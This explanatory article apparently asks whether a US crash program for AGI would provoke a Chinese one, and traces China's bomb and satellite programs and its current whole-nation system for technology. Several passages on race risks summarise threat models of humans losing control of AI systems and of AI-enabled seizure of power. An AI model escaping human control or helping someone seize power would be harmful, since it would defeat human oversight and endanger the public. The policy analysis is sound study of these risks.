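# China's whole-nation system as a likely answer to a US crash program for AGI

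## What is the argument that a US crash program would bring a Chinese one?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive work. Private companies lead the effort to build it in the United States. Since 2024, some people in Washington have wanted the government to lead instead, through a crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A crash program is an urgent, state-led and state-funded effort that concentrates money, talent and equipment on one technical goal.

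One objection to a US crash program for AGI is that China would start its own. China has a method for this, the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), which concentrates national resources on a few strategic goals under Communist Party direction. China built its nuclear weapons and first satellite this way, and under Xi Jinping the Party promotes a "new-type" version that combines Party direction with markets and private firms.

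Several Chinese institutions would have a part in such a decision. The Politburo, about two dozen senior Party officials led by Xi, sets the main lines of national policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns them into plans for ministries and provinces. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) registers AI services that are open to the public and checks their political content.

Translators often render the Chinese term 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence". But *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for a US congressional commission, points out that Chinese documents use the term for broadly capable AI and do not equate such systems with human intelligence. A Chinese plan that names 通用人工智能 as a goal may therefore aim at something well short of AGI.

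### What Washington has proposed and done

The call for a crash program came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on the security side of the relationship with China. The Commission can recommend but not legislate. Its annual report of November 2024 contained 32 recommendations. In the top one, as MeriTalk reported, the Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted the government to fund AI, cloud and data center companies at a scale to match that goal. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority in the US defense procurement system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others.

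This proposal meets every part of the definition of a crash program, but the reasoning behind it was thin. Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter, noted that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the report of some 800 pages, and judged that the passage read like an insertion. Axios (2025), which interviewed two commissioners, described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China. However, Congress has not set up the program.

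The Genesis Mission resembles a crash program for AGI in its urgency and state leadership, but its goal is to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition but does not make AGI the target. The order directs the Department of Energy to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a single platform, and to use it to train AI models that speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials.

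On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The same day he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended, and to work to keep their tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. An accord of this kind adds some oversight of private development without putting the state in charge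 of it.

The "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is a committee, not a research laboratory, although it sounds the most like a crash program. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* describes its job as coordinating federal efforts and reporting within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. A Justice Department task force followed on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals. In its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the attorney general says that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators".

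By early December 2026 Washington had announced no crash program for AGI. In the latest news on the accord, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported on 4 December that officials had met the companies, which promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027. Clayton's report is due at about the same time and could recommend a larger role for the state. He has told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

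### The argument in premises

Suppose Washington did launch such a program. The argument that China would follow, and that everyone would be worse off for it, has five premises:

1. Beijing would notice the US program.
2. It would read the program as a threat to China.
3. It has the machinery to answer.
4. It would choose to answer in kind, with a crash program of its own for AGI.
5. The Chinese program would raise the risk of disaster.

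All five have to be true. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published a month after the Commission's recommendation, makes the fullest case for the first two premises. It concerns artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper accepts two assumptions of those who want a race and works out what follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that this requires a very fast jump in capability, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and a system that can undermine nuclear deterrence. The second assumption is that states are rational, well informed and concerned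 above all with their own survival.

If a US project could disable China's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack, China's leaders have reason to treat it as a threat to their state's existence before it is finished, because afterwards it would be too late to respond. Katzke and Futerman see only three cases in which this would not follow. China might not understand the implications of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, which they think unlikely given the data centers, electricity, chips and researchers involved; even the original Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might believe that it could win, which would require a race so close that it left no time for caution.

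Few people would dispute that Beijing would notice a US crash program, since funding from Congress and the speeches made to win it would be public. A more realistic worry is that Beijing might see a crash program where none exists. A body called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the top US intelligence official, could look from abroad like more than a coordinating committee.

Whether Beijing would feel threatened is less certain, and much depends on the difference between AGI and superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman concede that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by building it first. Chinese leaders who saw AGI this way would have less reason to panic at an American head start. Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest if Chinese leaders share the beliefs of the Americans who call for a race, but outsiders can rarely check the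 private views of such a small group.

China's atomic bomb program shows that the Party can mobilize scientists and factories for a single goal, even when the country is poor. But AGI may require things that mobilization cannot quickly supply, mainly compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. US export controls restrict China's access to the advanced chips that provide it. Based on public data, Luong lists the largest training run of 2025 at 5 × 10^26 operations in the US and 1.5 × 10^25 in China, a ratio of about 33 to 1. China may therefore be able to start a crash program that it cannot finish, but the argument depends only on China starting one.

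### Would Beijing answer in kind?

The disagreement is sharpest here. Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and arms only out of fear that the other is arming. States, they write, "will only race if they believe others will". People often describe an arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, so restraint is hopeless.

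Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with made-up payoffs. If their table is read the way their text requires, two states that both hold back get 10 each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With these payoffs, a state can be quite suspicious of its rival and still do better by holding back. They conclude that even imperfect verification of a treaty could keep both sides from racing.

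In the same model, Beijing would learn from a US crash program that Washington is racing, *p* would fall to nearly zero, and racing would become China's best reply. The model gives this result partly because it allows only two moves. A real government has others, and Katzke and Futerman spend more pages on them than on a copied program. China might steal the American research and model weights (the trained parameters that make up a model), or attack the data centers if security were too tight for theft. Neither would need a Chinese crash program, and a state that expected to steal the result might see little point in paying for its own. China might also carry on as before. *The Manhattan Trap* gives good reasons to expect some hostile reaction, but weaker reasons to expect a crash program.

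An opposite objection is that China is racing already, so an American program would provoke nothing new. This view may have been behind the Commission's proposal, and at least one commissioner held it. "China is racing towards AGI," Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the defense software company Palantir, told Reuters in remarks carried by ThePrint. The Commission's 2024 report also called the two countries "neck and neck", but the sentence, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, is about critical technologies in general, not AGI specifically.

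If Helberg was right, China is already racing, and the trust dilemma instead implies that the best American reply is to race too. Others deny that China is racing to AGI. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI", and that they want to put AI to use. The Commission's own recent work is also hard to reconcile with Helberg's remark. Luong finds that China follows "a fundamentally different theory" of how a country wins leadership in AI, through widespread adoption and steady improvement, but leaves open whether China prefers this course or has adapted to a shortage of chips.

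"Racing" is also a matter of degree. A government can support AGI research today and support it ten times as much after a shock. The claim that China is already racing would defeat the argument only if Beijing were already committing about as much as it ever would. Evidence that some Chinese officials or companies want AGI doesn't show that Beijing is near that limit.

### Would the answer raise the risk?

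Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes people more likely to lose control of the AI systems they build, because states under pressure move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. They also warn of war, and that whoever controls such a system could seize power at home. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are similarly critical of a US national project and list "arms race" first among its drawbacks. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects human extinction by default if companies or states build superintelligence soon.

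Their ratings deserve a closer look, because they compare a national project with the present arrangement, in which the government leaves AI mostly to private firms:

| Risk | Private firms, light regulation | US national project |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High |
| Misuse by malicious actors | High | Low |
| War between great powers | Mid | High |
| Lock-in of a bad regime or values | Mid | High |

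Two researchers assigned the ratings by judgment, on a scale with only three levels. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that a crash program raises the risks of war and lasting tyranny. Loss of control already has the highest rating without a crash program, so the scale could not show an increase. The misuse rating falls because a central project can guard its models better than many competing firms can.

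That last point complicates the fifth premise. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download, and a secretive state program might end this practice for the most dangerous ones. A Chinese crash program could therefore lower the risk from criminals and terrorists while raising the risk of war. People who agree on everything Beijing would do will still judge the program differently depending on which risk they fear more.

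## How did China build its bombs and its first satellite?

The Party's model for a concentrated national effort is Two Bombs, One Satellite, a name the Chinese government coined in 1999 for a set of linked weapons and space programs from the Mao era. China lost its main foreign supplier halfway through the work, but the programs produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967, missiles to carry such weapons, and a satellite in 1970.

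### The decision of January 1955

American nuclear threats helped start the program. In September 1954 Chinese guns shelled Jinmen, an island off the mainland held by the rival Nationalist government on Taiwan. The United States supported the Nationalists and threatened China with nuclear attack. The Nuclear Museum describes similar American threats over Chinese support for the communists in French Indochina.

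Mao Zedong's interest in the bomb began before this crisis. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, traces it to the 1940s. Mao called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but soon afterwards the head of the Party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. In 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet atomic test and hinted that Soviet weapons would protect China, but Mao left Moscow more determined for China to have its own.

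By January 1955 Mao also had the means to begin a nuclear weapons program. Prospectors had made progress in finding uranium in two provinces, and the Soviet Union had offered some help with nuclear research. On 15 January Mao and other Party leaders heard reports from the minister of geology, his deputy and the physicist Qian Sanqiang, and approved the program under the code name 02. Mao told the meeting, "As long as we have people and resources, we can create miracles!"

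Mao's decision to build the bomb is a weaker precedent for a Chinese response to an American AGI program than it first looks. He already wanted the bomb, and he wanted it more after the United States, which had had it for nearly ten years, threatened to attack China.

In public, China spoke only of peaceful uses of atomic energy. The national science plan of 1956 listed atomic energy first among its twelve research priorities and did not mention a weapon. Chen (2025), in *Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*, writes that the plan was cover for the bomb. Chen is a historian at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state's main research organization, and the academy's own journal published the article, so it is close to an official account.

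### Soviet help and its withdrawal

Two weeks after the secret meeting, Premier Zhou Enlai told the State Council that "we are far behind in this area" and set out a plan to use Soviet technical assistance to catch up (*Address by Zhou Enlai at the Plenary Session*, 1955). The Wilson Center counts six nuclear accords between the two countries from 1955 to 1958. Under them the Soviet Union helped look for uranium, supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), and trained Chinese personnel. According to Chen, Qian Sanqiang took 39 scientists and students to the Soviet Union in late 1955, and from 1956 China sent more than 130 people to work at an international nuclear institute in Dubna, near Moscow.

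In 1957 the Soviet Union extended its help to weapons. It agreed to help China enrich uranium, extract plutonium, design warheads and build missiles, and promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb. Shen and Xia attribute this generosity to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's need for political support. He had wanted Mao's support in the power struggle after Stalin's death, and in 1957 he rewarded Mao for backing him against rivals who had tried to remove him.

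Soviet generosity ended quickly. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev concluded that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. China then failed to hand over an American Sidewinder missile that it had captured. In June 1959 the Soviet Union broke its promise to provide the teaching model, and by August 1960 the last of its nuclear advisers had gone home. Many projects stalled because equipment had not arrived, designs were incomplete or nobody in China had the expertise to finish them.

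In July 1959 Zhou relayed the leadership's decision to start from scratch and build a bomb within eight years. Project 596, named after the year and month of the Soviet refusal, took a little over five.

Historians disagree about how much of this achievement was China's own. Chinese histories dwell on the independent work after 1959, according to Shen and Xia, who argue that Soviet aid had already helped China establish a comprehensive nuclear industry, so the withdrawal came too late to stop the program. The standard history in English, *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) by John Lewis and Xue Litai, is somewhere between these views. As Publishers Weekly's review summarizes the book, Soviet help was critical in the early stages, but the Chinese did most of the work alone.

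Shen and Xia also correct Lewis and Xue on Soviet motives. Lewis and Xue wrote that Moscow needed Chinese uranium and unofficially pledged full-scale help in the winter of 1955–56 to get it. Chinese foreign ministry files show that in July 1956 the Soviet Union itself proposed that China begin running its uranium mines independently.

The gap between the official Chinese account and the others has narrowed. Chen acknowledges the Soviet reactor, cyclotron and training, and writes that China first placed its hopes in the Soviet Union and was then forced into self-reliance. The uranium for the first bomb depended on both Soviet help and China's own work. It came from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou that China began building in 1958, while the Soviet Union was still helping with enrichment, and finished after that help had ended.

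### The dispute during the famine

The Soviet withdrawal coincided with a famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialize China rapidly. In 1961 and 1962, senior officials disagreed over whether to continue with the bombs and the satellite. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies 1958-1972* describes a division between Mao, who saw the nuclear program in ideological terms, and Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, who weighed its costs against its benefits.

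The program's supporters won an important decision while people were still going hungry. The Chinese Communist Party Central Committee's *Decision with respect to Several Issues Concerning Strengthening Atomic Energy Industrial Infrastructure* (1961), dated 16 July, calls for reserving more resources exclusively for nuclear work. The Committee sent it to the state commissions for planning, the economy and science, the military, the ministries concerned, and the Party department that controls appointments. Together, these bodies held most of what the program needed.

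The shortage affected the program even though it was protected. The Institute of Atomic Energy, the country's main nuclear research center, lost almost 2,000 staff during the famine years, though Chen notes that most of them went to new sites in the nuclear industry. The state had so little money that it could pay only for work directly related to the bombs.

In 1962 the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry, proposed a two-year plan to test a bomb in 1964. Mao approved it and told everyone involved to cooperate fully. The Politburo then created a committee to enforce this cooperation.

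### One committee above the ministries

Zhou Enlai chaired the fifteen-member Central Special Committee, whose other members were seven vice premiers and seven ministers. The committee directed nuclear production, construction, weapons research and testing. It checked whether the organizations involved were keeping to their plans, and could move people, materials and money between them as needed. At its second meeting, on 29 November 1962, it decided that the atomic bomb would come before the other advanced weapons.

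The committee had to be this senior because the Chinese state was much less orderly than its reputation suggests. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) describes the bureaucracy and economy of the Mao years as deeply fragmented and decentralized. A bomb required metals from one ministry, instruments from another and chemists from the Academy of Sciences, and each institution had other duties. Because the premier and the vice premiers sat on the committee, a ministry that was slow to deliver could appeal only to Mao and a handful of others.

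China put its nuclear weapons program ahead of other research. Chen reports that the Academy of Sciences devoted most of the research capacity of more than 30 institutes to over 300 projects for the program. Between 1959 and July 1965, the Institute of Atomic Energy transferred 914 scientists and engineers to other parts of the program and trained 1,706 more for the ministry's institutes and factories. Research on nuclear power stations and on medical and agricultural uses stopped or shrank as soon as the weapons work began in earnest.

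Some fields benefited because the program needed them. *“Two Bombs and One Satellite” and Chinese computer* (Xu and Si, 2025) describes how the electronic computer went from an academic subject to a strategic asset because the designers of bombs, missiles and satellites needed calculations. Chinese planners called this approach "letting tasks lead disciplines".

Institutes sorted their work by how closely it related to the weapon. Specialized departments did the core research, existing groups took on the supporting research with extra staff and equipment, and long-range theoretical work that involved no state secrets continued as before. In 1961 Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw defense science, told the nuclear ministry, the missile academy and the Academy of Sciences to work as one. The ministries, which until then had just handed problems to the institutes, began to explain what each part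 was for and to work out with the scientists which technical obstacles mattered most.

China pursued only some technical routes in parallel. The Manhattan Project had funded several methods of enriching uranium as well as the production of plutonium. China could not afford this, so it gave priority to a uranium bomb, and its first large plutonium reactor began operating only in October 1966. But it worked on two chemical processes for extracting plutonium, improving one it had learned from the Soviet Union and designing another.

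The more important parallel work was on the hydrogen bomb. *钱三强*, a short biography of Qian Sanqiang from Tsinghua University Press, credits him with setting up two groups in the early 1960s, one for theory and one for experiments, to prepare for it while the atomic bomb was still unfinished. This head start is one reason China needed only two years and eight months to get from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb.

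The program also separated technical authority from administrative authority. In the missile program, an administrative line of command managed staff, money, supplies and deadlines. A technical line ran from a chief designer, who was responsible for the whole missile, to deputies responsible for its main subsystems. The chief designer could therefore settle a conflict between, for example, the engine and the guidance system without having to manage the factories. China's missile industry has kept this arrangement. The Project 2049 Institute (2020), an American think tank, describes a chief designer for each variant of an intercontinental missile and a deputy with overall responsibility for guidance, navigation and control.

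The nuclear program had a similar division of labor. From 1958, a 25-member nuclear science committee at the Academy of Sciences set research priorities and assigned work to laboratories. Its members included leading physicists and the heads of universities and institutes. Chen calls it the highest "brain trust" under the Central Special Committee, which could enforce the scientists' recommendations.

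Accounts differ on who was in charge. Feigenbaum (2003), in *China's Techno-Warriors*, emphasizes the military and what he sees as its distinctive approach to developing the country. The political scientist Taylor Fravel emphasizes the Party leadership in a passage of *Active Defense* reprinted in ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*. The two views are compatible, since a general, Zhang Aiping, ran the preparations for the first test but reported directly to Zhou over a special telephone line.

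### Three tests and a satellite

The Lanzhou plant had enriched enough uranium for a bomb by January 1964. In September the Central Special Committee debated whether to test it in October or wait until the following spring, and Zhou put both options to Mao and Liu Shaoqi. "Since it will scare people, let's do it earlier," Mao replied. On 16 October 1964 the bomb exploded on a tower at Lop Nur, in the Xinjiang desert, with the force of 22 kilotons of TNT. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) documents that the program's progress had surprised American analysts more than once.

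Soon afterwards Zhou passed on a schedule that called for an air-dropped bomb in 1965, a nuclear-armed missile in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. China fired a missile with a live warhead in October 1966. On 17 June 1967 a bomber dropped a 3.3-megaton hydrogen bomb over Lop Nur, with 150 times the yield of the first test.

The satellite took two attempts. In 1958, a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the Academy of Sciences proposed putting a satellite into orbit before 1 October 1959, the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic. Nobody in China yet knew enough about rockets to do this. In January 1959 Zhang Jingfu, who led the project, postponed it and switched to simpler research rockets. In December 1964 the geophysicist Zhao Jiuzhang proposed resuming work on the satellite, and a new project began the following August. By then China had been developing missiles for several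 years. Once the bombs had worked, the Central Special Committee gave more of its attention to missiles and satellites. The satellite, Dong Fang Hong 1 ("The East is Red"), reached orbit on 24 April 1970, making China the fifth country to launch a satellite on its own rocket.

The two attempts had the same political backing, and the first failed because the technology beneath it was missing.

### What it cost

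There is no agreed estimate of what the whole program cost. Foreign analysts could list what a nuclear program requires and price it in dollars, but they largely had to guess at the burden on the Chinese economy, because neither the official nor the black-market exchange rate reflected what things cost in China. The CIA's declassified paper *Cost of the Program* estimated that all military and related spending might be around 10 percent of China's gross national product, somewhat more than in France or Britain. That spending covered more than bombs and missiles, so the figure is an upper limit on their share.

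Manpower is easier to trace at individual sites than across the whole program. The nuclear research institute began in 1950 with little more than a dozen researchers. According to Chen, it had 377 scientific and technical staff at the end of 1956, and 1,884 with a higher education in the first half of 1960. Tens of thousands of laborers and prisoners built the test site at Lop Nur under harsh conditions.

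### The scientists

The program depended on people who had studied abroad. In 1999 the government gave a medal to 23 scientists for their work on it, and 19 of them had trained at foreign universities, most often in the United States or Britain. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign against supposed enemies within the Party and among the educated. Radicals treated many scientists with foreign degrees as spies. That August, Zhou drew up a list of people to protect, and Mao approved it. Qian Xuesen was one of the few scientists on it.

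Others who were just as important to the program had no such protection. In June 1968 members of a Red Guard faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, an expert on rocket materials who had studied in Birmingham. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had revived the satellite project, killed himself the same year, before the launch. The worst persecution took place at the nuclear weapons center in Qinghai province. By September 1971 more than 4,000 of its staff had been persecuted. More than 310 were permanently disabled, over 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five.

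The Defence Horizon Journal's *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* attributes the program's success partly to the Central Committee and the military protecting it from Mao's interventions. That is a fair description of the years up to the hydrogen bomb, but it is hard to reconcile with the deaths of 1968 and the toll in Qinghai. The leadership valued the weapons more consistently than it valued the people who made them. Chen's history, which ends in 1967, omits the persecution, although the state later honored Yao as a martyr.

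### The conditions for success

The satellite plan of 1958 shows that political will and a powerful committee were not enough by themselves. Four other conditions made the program possible, and its value as a precedent for AGI depends on how far those conditions would hold again.

*Everyone knew the goal was feasible.* The United States had exploded an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949. Both had hydrogen bombs before China began serious work on one, and both had satellites. Chinese scientists still had to work out for themselves how to build the bombs and the satellite, but they knew it was possible. They could also learn from foreign research. The academy's nuclear science committee published several journals and dozens of books, mostly translations, on subjects from uranium chemistry to reactor materials.

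*The state was the only customer.* It ordered the bomb, paid for it and decided whether it was good enough. The standard was simply that the bomb had to explode. No one had to persuade buyers, compete with a cheaper product or manufacture in large numbers. The system was much better at building a first example than at mass production. Cheung notes that the program's originality stayed mostly within research and development, and that China produced few strategic weapons under Mao.

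*Price hardly mattered.* Leaders had kept the program going through a famine, and they were not going to stop it because enriched uranium was expensive. But few projects received this kind of support. Cheung names selectivity as a basic feature of the Mao-era model, in which the state had so little to spend on advanced technology that it reserved major funding for a handful of projects, chiefly those meant to deter an attack.

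*The bottlenecks were few, and planners could identify them.* The hardest part of making a uranium bomb is getting enough uranium-235, the type that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium, and the rest is almost all a slightly heavier type. At Lanzhou, engineers pumped uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, through membranes with microscopic pores. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Each stage enriches the gas by only a tiny amount, so a plant has to repeat the step a great many times.

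The gas and the membrane were therefore two of the critical items, and China had to learn to make both. Chen describes how planners put producing the gas and controlling its quality first, ahead of other urgent work such as the neutron source that sets off the chain reaction. Scientists built a plant that made the gas by a simplified method, and they also produced the membrane. The first test came nine months after Lanzhou had delivered enough uranium for a bomb.

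## How does the whole-nation system work today?

The whole-nation system lost most of its money after Mao's death, when Deng Xiaoping put economic growth ahead of strategic weapons. Even high-level technology programs had what Cheung calls "shoestring budgets". Weapons research recovered first. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in what Washington called an accident. Beijing responded with the 995 program, an urgent effort under the top leadership to develop weapons that could keep American forces at a distance, such as anti-ship ballistic missiles.

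The system returned to civilian technology twenty years later, in October 2019, when the Party's Central Committee called for a "new-type" whole-nation system for core technologies. Jamestown Foundation's *How Xi’s ‘New National System’ Centralizes Innovation to Counter Tech Containment* links the timing to the growing risk that the United States and its allies would cut China off from advanced technology.

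### What is new about it

In 2022 a Party commission chaired by Xi defined the new system. The state still chooses the targets, which are major national needs and technologies whose supply foreigners can cut off. But the market keeps its "decisive role" in allocating resources, and demand from China's large domestic market is supposed to help pay for the work.

Chinese analysts whom Cheung cites see two changes from the past. Teams now form through competition across many industries, whereas a project used to go to a single research organization. The Chang'e 4 mission to the far side of the Moon, for example, was open to bids from outside the space industry. Companies and investors also now supply part of the money.

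The first of these contrasts is overstated, since dozens of institutes had worked on the bomb. The larger change is in funding. Mao's planners could assign a factory to the bomb without losing any customers. A private company today has shareholders and competitors, and the state needs it to invest its own money. The Party therefore describes companies as co-creators of national strategy, and it has begun to let them make some of the decisions a partner would expect to make.

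The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, sets out these choices. A company that leads a state research project will have more freedom to choose the technical route, pick its partners and divide the money, according to the English text in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Companies will also have a larger say in national decisions about technology. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Ben Murphy, a translator of Chinese policy documents at Georgetown University, argues that Beijing repeats its promises to companies because too many Chinese discoveries still come from state institutes that have little idea how to sell them.

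### Who decides

The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, is the nearest modern equivalent of Zhou Enlai's committee. It replaced four separate leadership groups. Its head, Ding Xuexiang, is a vice premier and sits on the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. He trained as a materials scientist and was Xi's chief of staff for ten years.

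The commission reviews national technology strategy, chooses the major research projects and coordinates the national laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles its daily work. By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions, many led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and governor.

Ding has a harder job than Zhou had, because the system is far larger and more commercial and his commission deals mainly with civilian research. Two other bodies oversee defense technology and technology with both civilian and military uses. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the commission copes, since most of its membership is secret and it announced none of the three full meetings it had held by the start of 2024. Of the major projects the commission had approved by mid-2024, the government had named only one, on deep-earth exploration and minerals.

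Below the commission, the national laboratories are supposed to lead the largest state research tasks, with support from a wider group of "national key laboratories". The other members of what officials call the country's strategic scientific forces are universities, the Academy of Sciences and leading technology companies.

### One problem, from list to review

Industrial software, which engineers use to design and test machines before building them, shows how a problem moves through this system. In 2018 *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper close to the science ministry, ran a series on 35 foreign-controlled "chokepoint" technologies, including software for designing aircraft. A year later the Chinese Academy of Engineering compared 26 industrial sectors with the world's best and put industrial software and operating systems among the five furthest behind.

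Once a problem is on such a list, the state has to find someone to solve it. For industrial software it used an innovation consortium, a standing alliance of companies, universities and research institutes. About two dozen of these report to the agency that supervises the central government's own companies. A state-owned company leads each one, and private firms can join. According to Cheung, central agencies set up the most important consortia and choose their leaders.

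Planners can also use an open competition, known as *jiebang guashuai* (揭榜挂帅), roughly "take down the notice and take command". An agency publishes a specific technical problem, teams bid to solve it, and the winner runs the project regardless of seniority. In a variant called "horse racing", several teams work on the same problem in parallel, and the sponsor drops the weaker ones as results come in. Both methods address a weakness of the older system, in which well-connected institutes could expect funding even if they were not the best choice.

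The five-year plan combines several sources of funding. The central government shares the cost of major projects with provinces, and it wants to try prizes and subsidies that it pays only after a team has delivered. State investment funds invest once a result is ready to become a product. They typically invest alongside private investors, so that the state shares the risk and the investors help choose the companies. Beijing has relied on such funds most heavily in semiconductors. Banks also provide loans, and their lending to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, as Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in the DigiChina collection.

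The last step is review. Under the plan, users and the market are the main judges of applied research, while other scientists judge basic research by its originality. Engineering software that passes its official inspection should therefore count as a failure if no aircraft designer will use it. This standard is hard to meet because companies that have used foreign software for decades have little reason to switch. The state can help by buying the domestic product itself. The finance ministry has proposed taking 20 percent off the price of domestic goods when agencies compare bids, so a Chinese product offered at 100 yuan would beat a foreign one at 81.

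Industrial software has not yet completed this process. An updated assessment in 2023 projected that all five of the weakest sectors would still trail the world's leaders in 2030.

### What private firms owe in return

Analysts disagree about how much choice private companies have. Johnson (2025), in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, describes their partnership with the state as "unambiguous state integration". Under a 2025 government plan for intellectual property, companies that take part in major state projects must contribute their patents and know-how to national pools and accept centralized arbitration. Johnson expects AI companies such as DeepSeek to face such obligations increasingly, including sharing data, in return for capital, contracts and access to state data.

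In DigiChina's collection, Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, describes a looser system, in which the state makes its preferred choice the cheapest one rather than telling companies which models to build or which chips to use. Some data centers that run Chinese-made AI chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for electricity. The AI company Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public-sector customers had in effect begun to require it.

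The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The strictest rules Johnson describes apply to companies that take state projects, and Sun explains why so many companies want those projects. But such incentives work best when the state's aims are also profitable for companies. They would work less well if Beijing wanted a company to give up paying customers for years to pursue a distant goal. The state would then have to use orders or much more money.

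### How AI entered the system

In April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018 (CSET, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo*, 2025). Xi told officials to make full use of the new-type whole-nation system for AI. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, read this as a balance between strong government support and reliance on the market.

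The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met on 3 June 2025 to turn Xi's instructions into policy. It promised more computing power, better industrial data, faster use of large models in factories, technical standards and tax incentives, as well as safeguards at each stage of development. Johnson calls this a mobilization, but he mentions no budget, lead laboratory or deadline in his account of the meeting. For the bomb, Zhou's committee had either set all three or had the power to do so.

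State-owned companies responded as the ministry wanted, by finding uses for AI. They have developed more than 1,000, according to *Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026). China Southern Power Grid, for example, uses AI to predict faults.

Xi's best-known call for a whole-nation push on AI is harder to confirm. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), relying on the *South China Morning Post*, reported that on 20 January 2026 Xi called AI "epoch-making" and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach to technological bottlenecks. Neither phrase is in the official summary, Xinhua's *Xi stresses securing good start for new five-year plan* (2026), or in the published speech, which the Beijing Institute of Technology reprinted for its Party members in 前沿交叉科学院党委's *2026 年 5 月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026). Xi may have used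 the phrases and an editor may have cut them, but they are weak evidence of a new campaign for AI.

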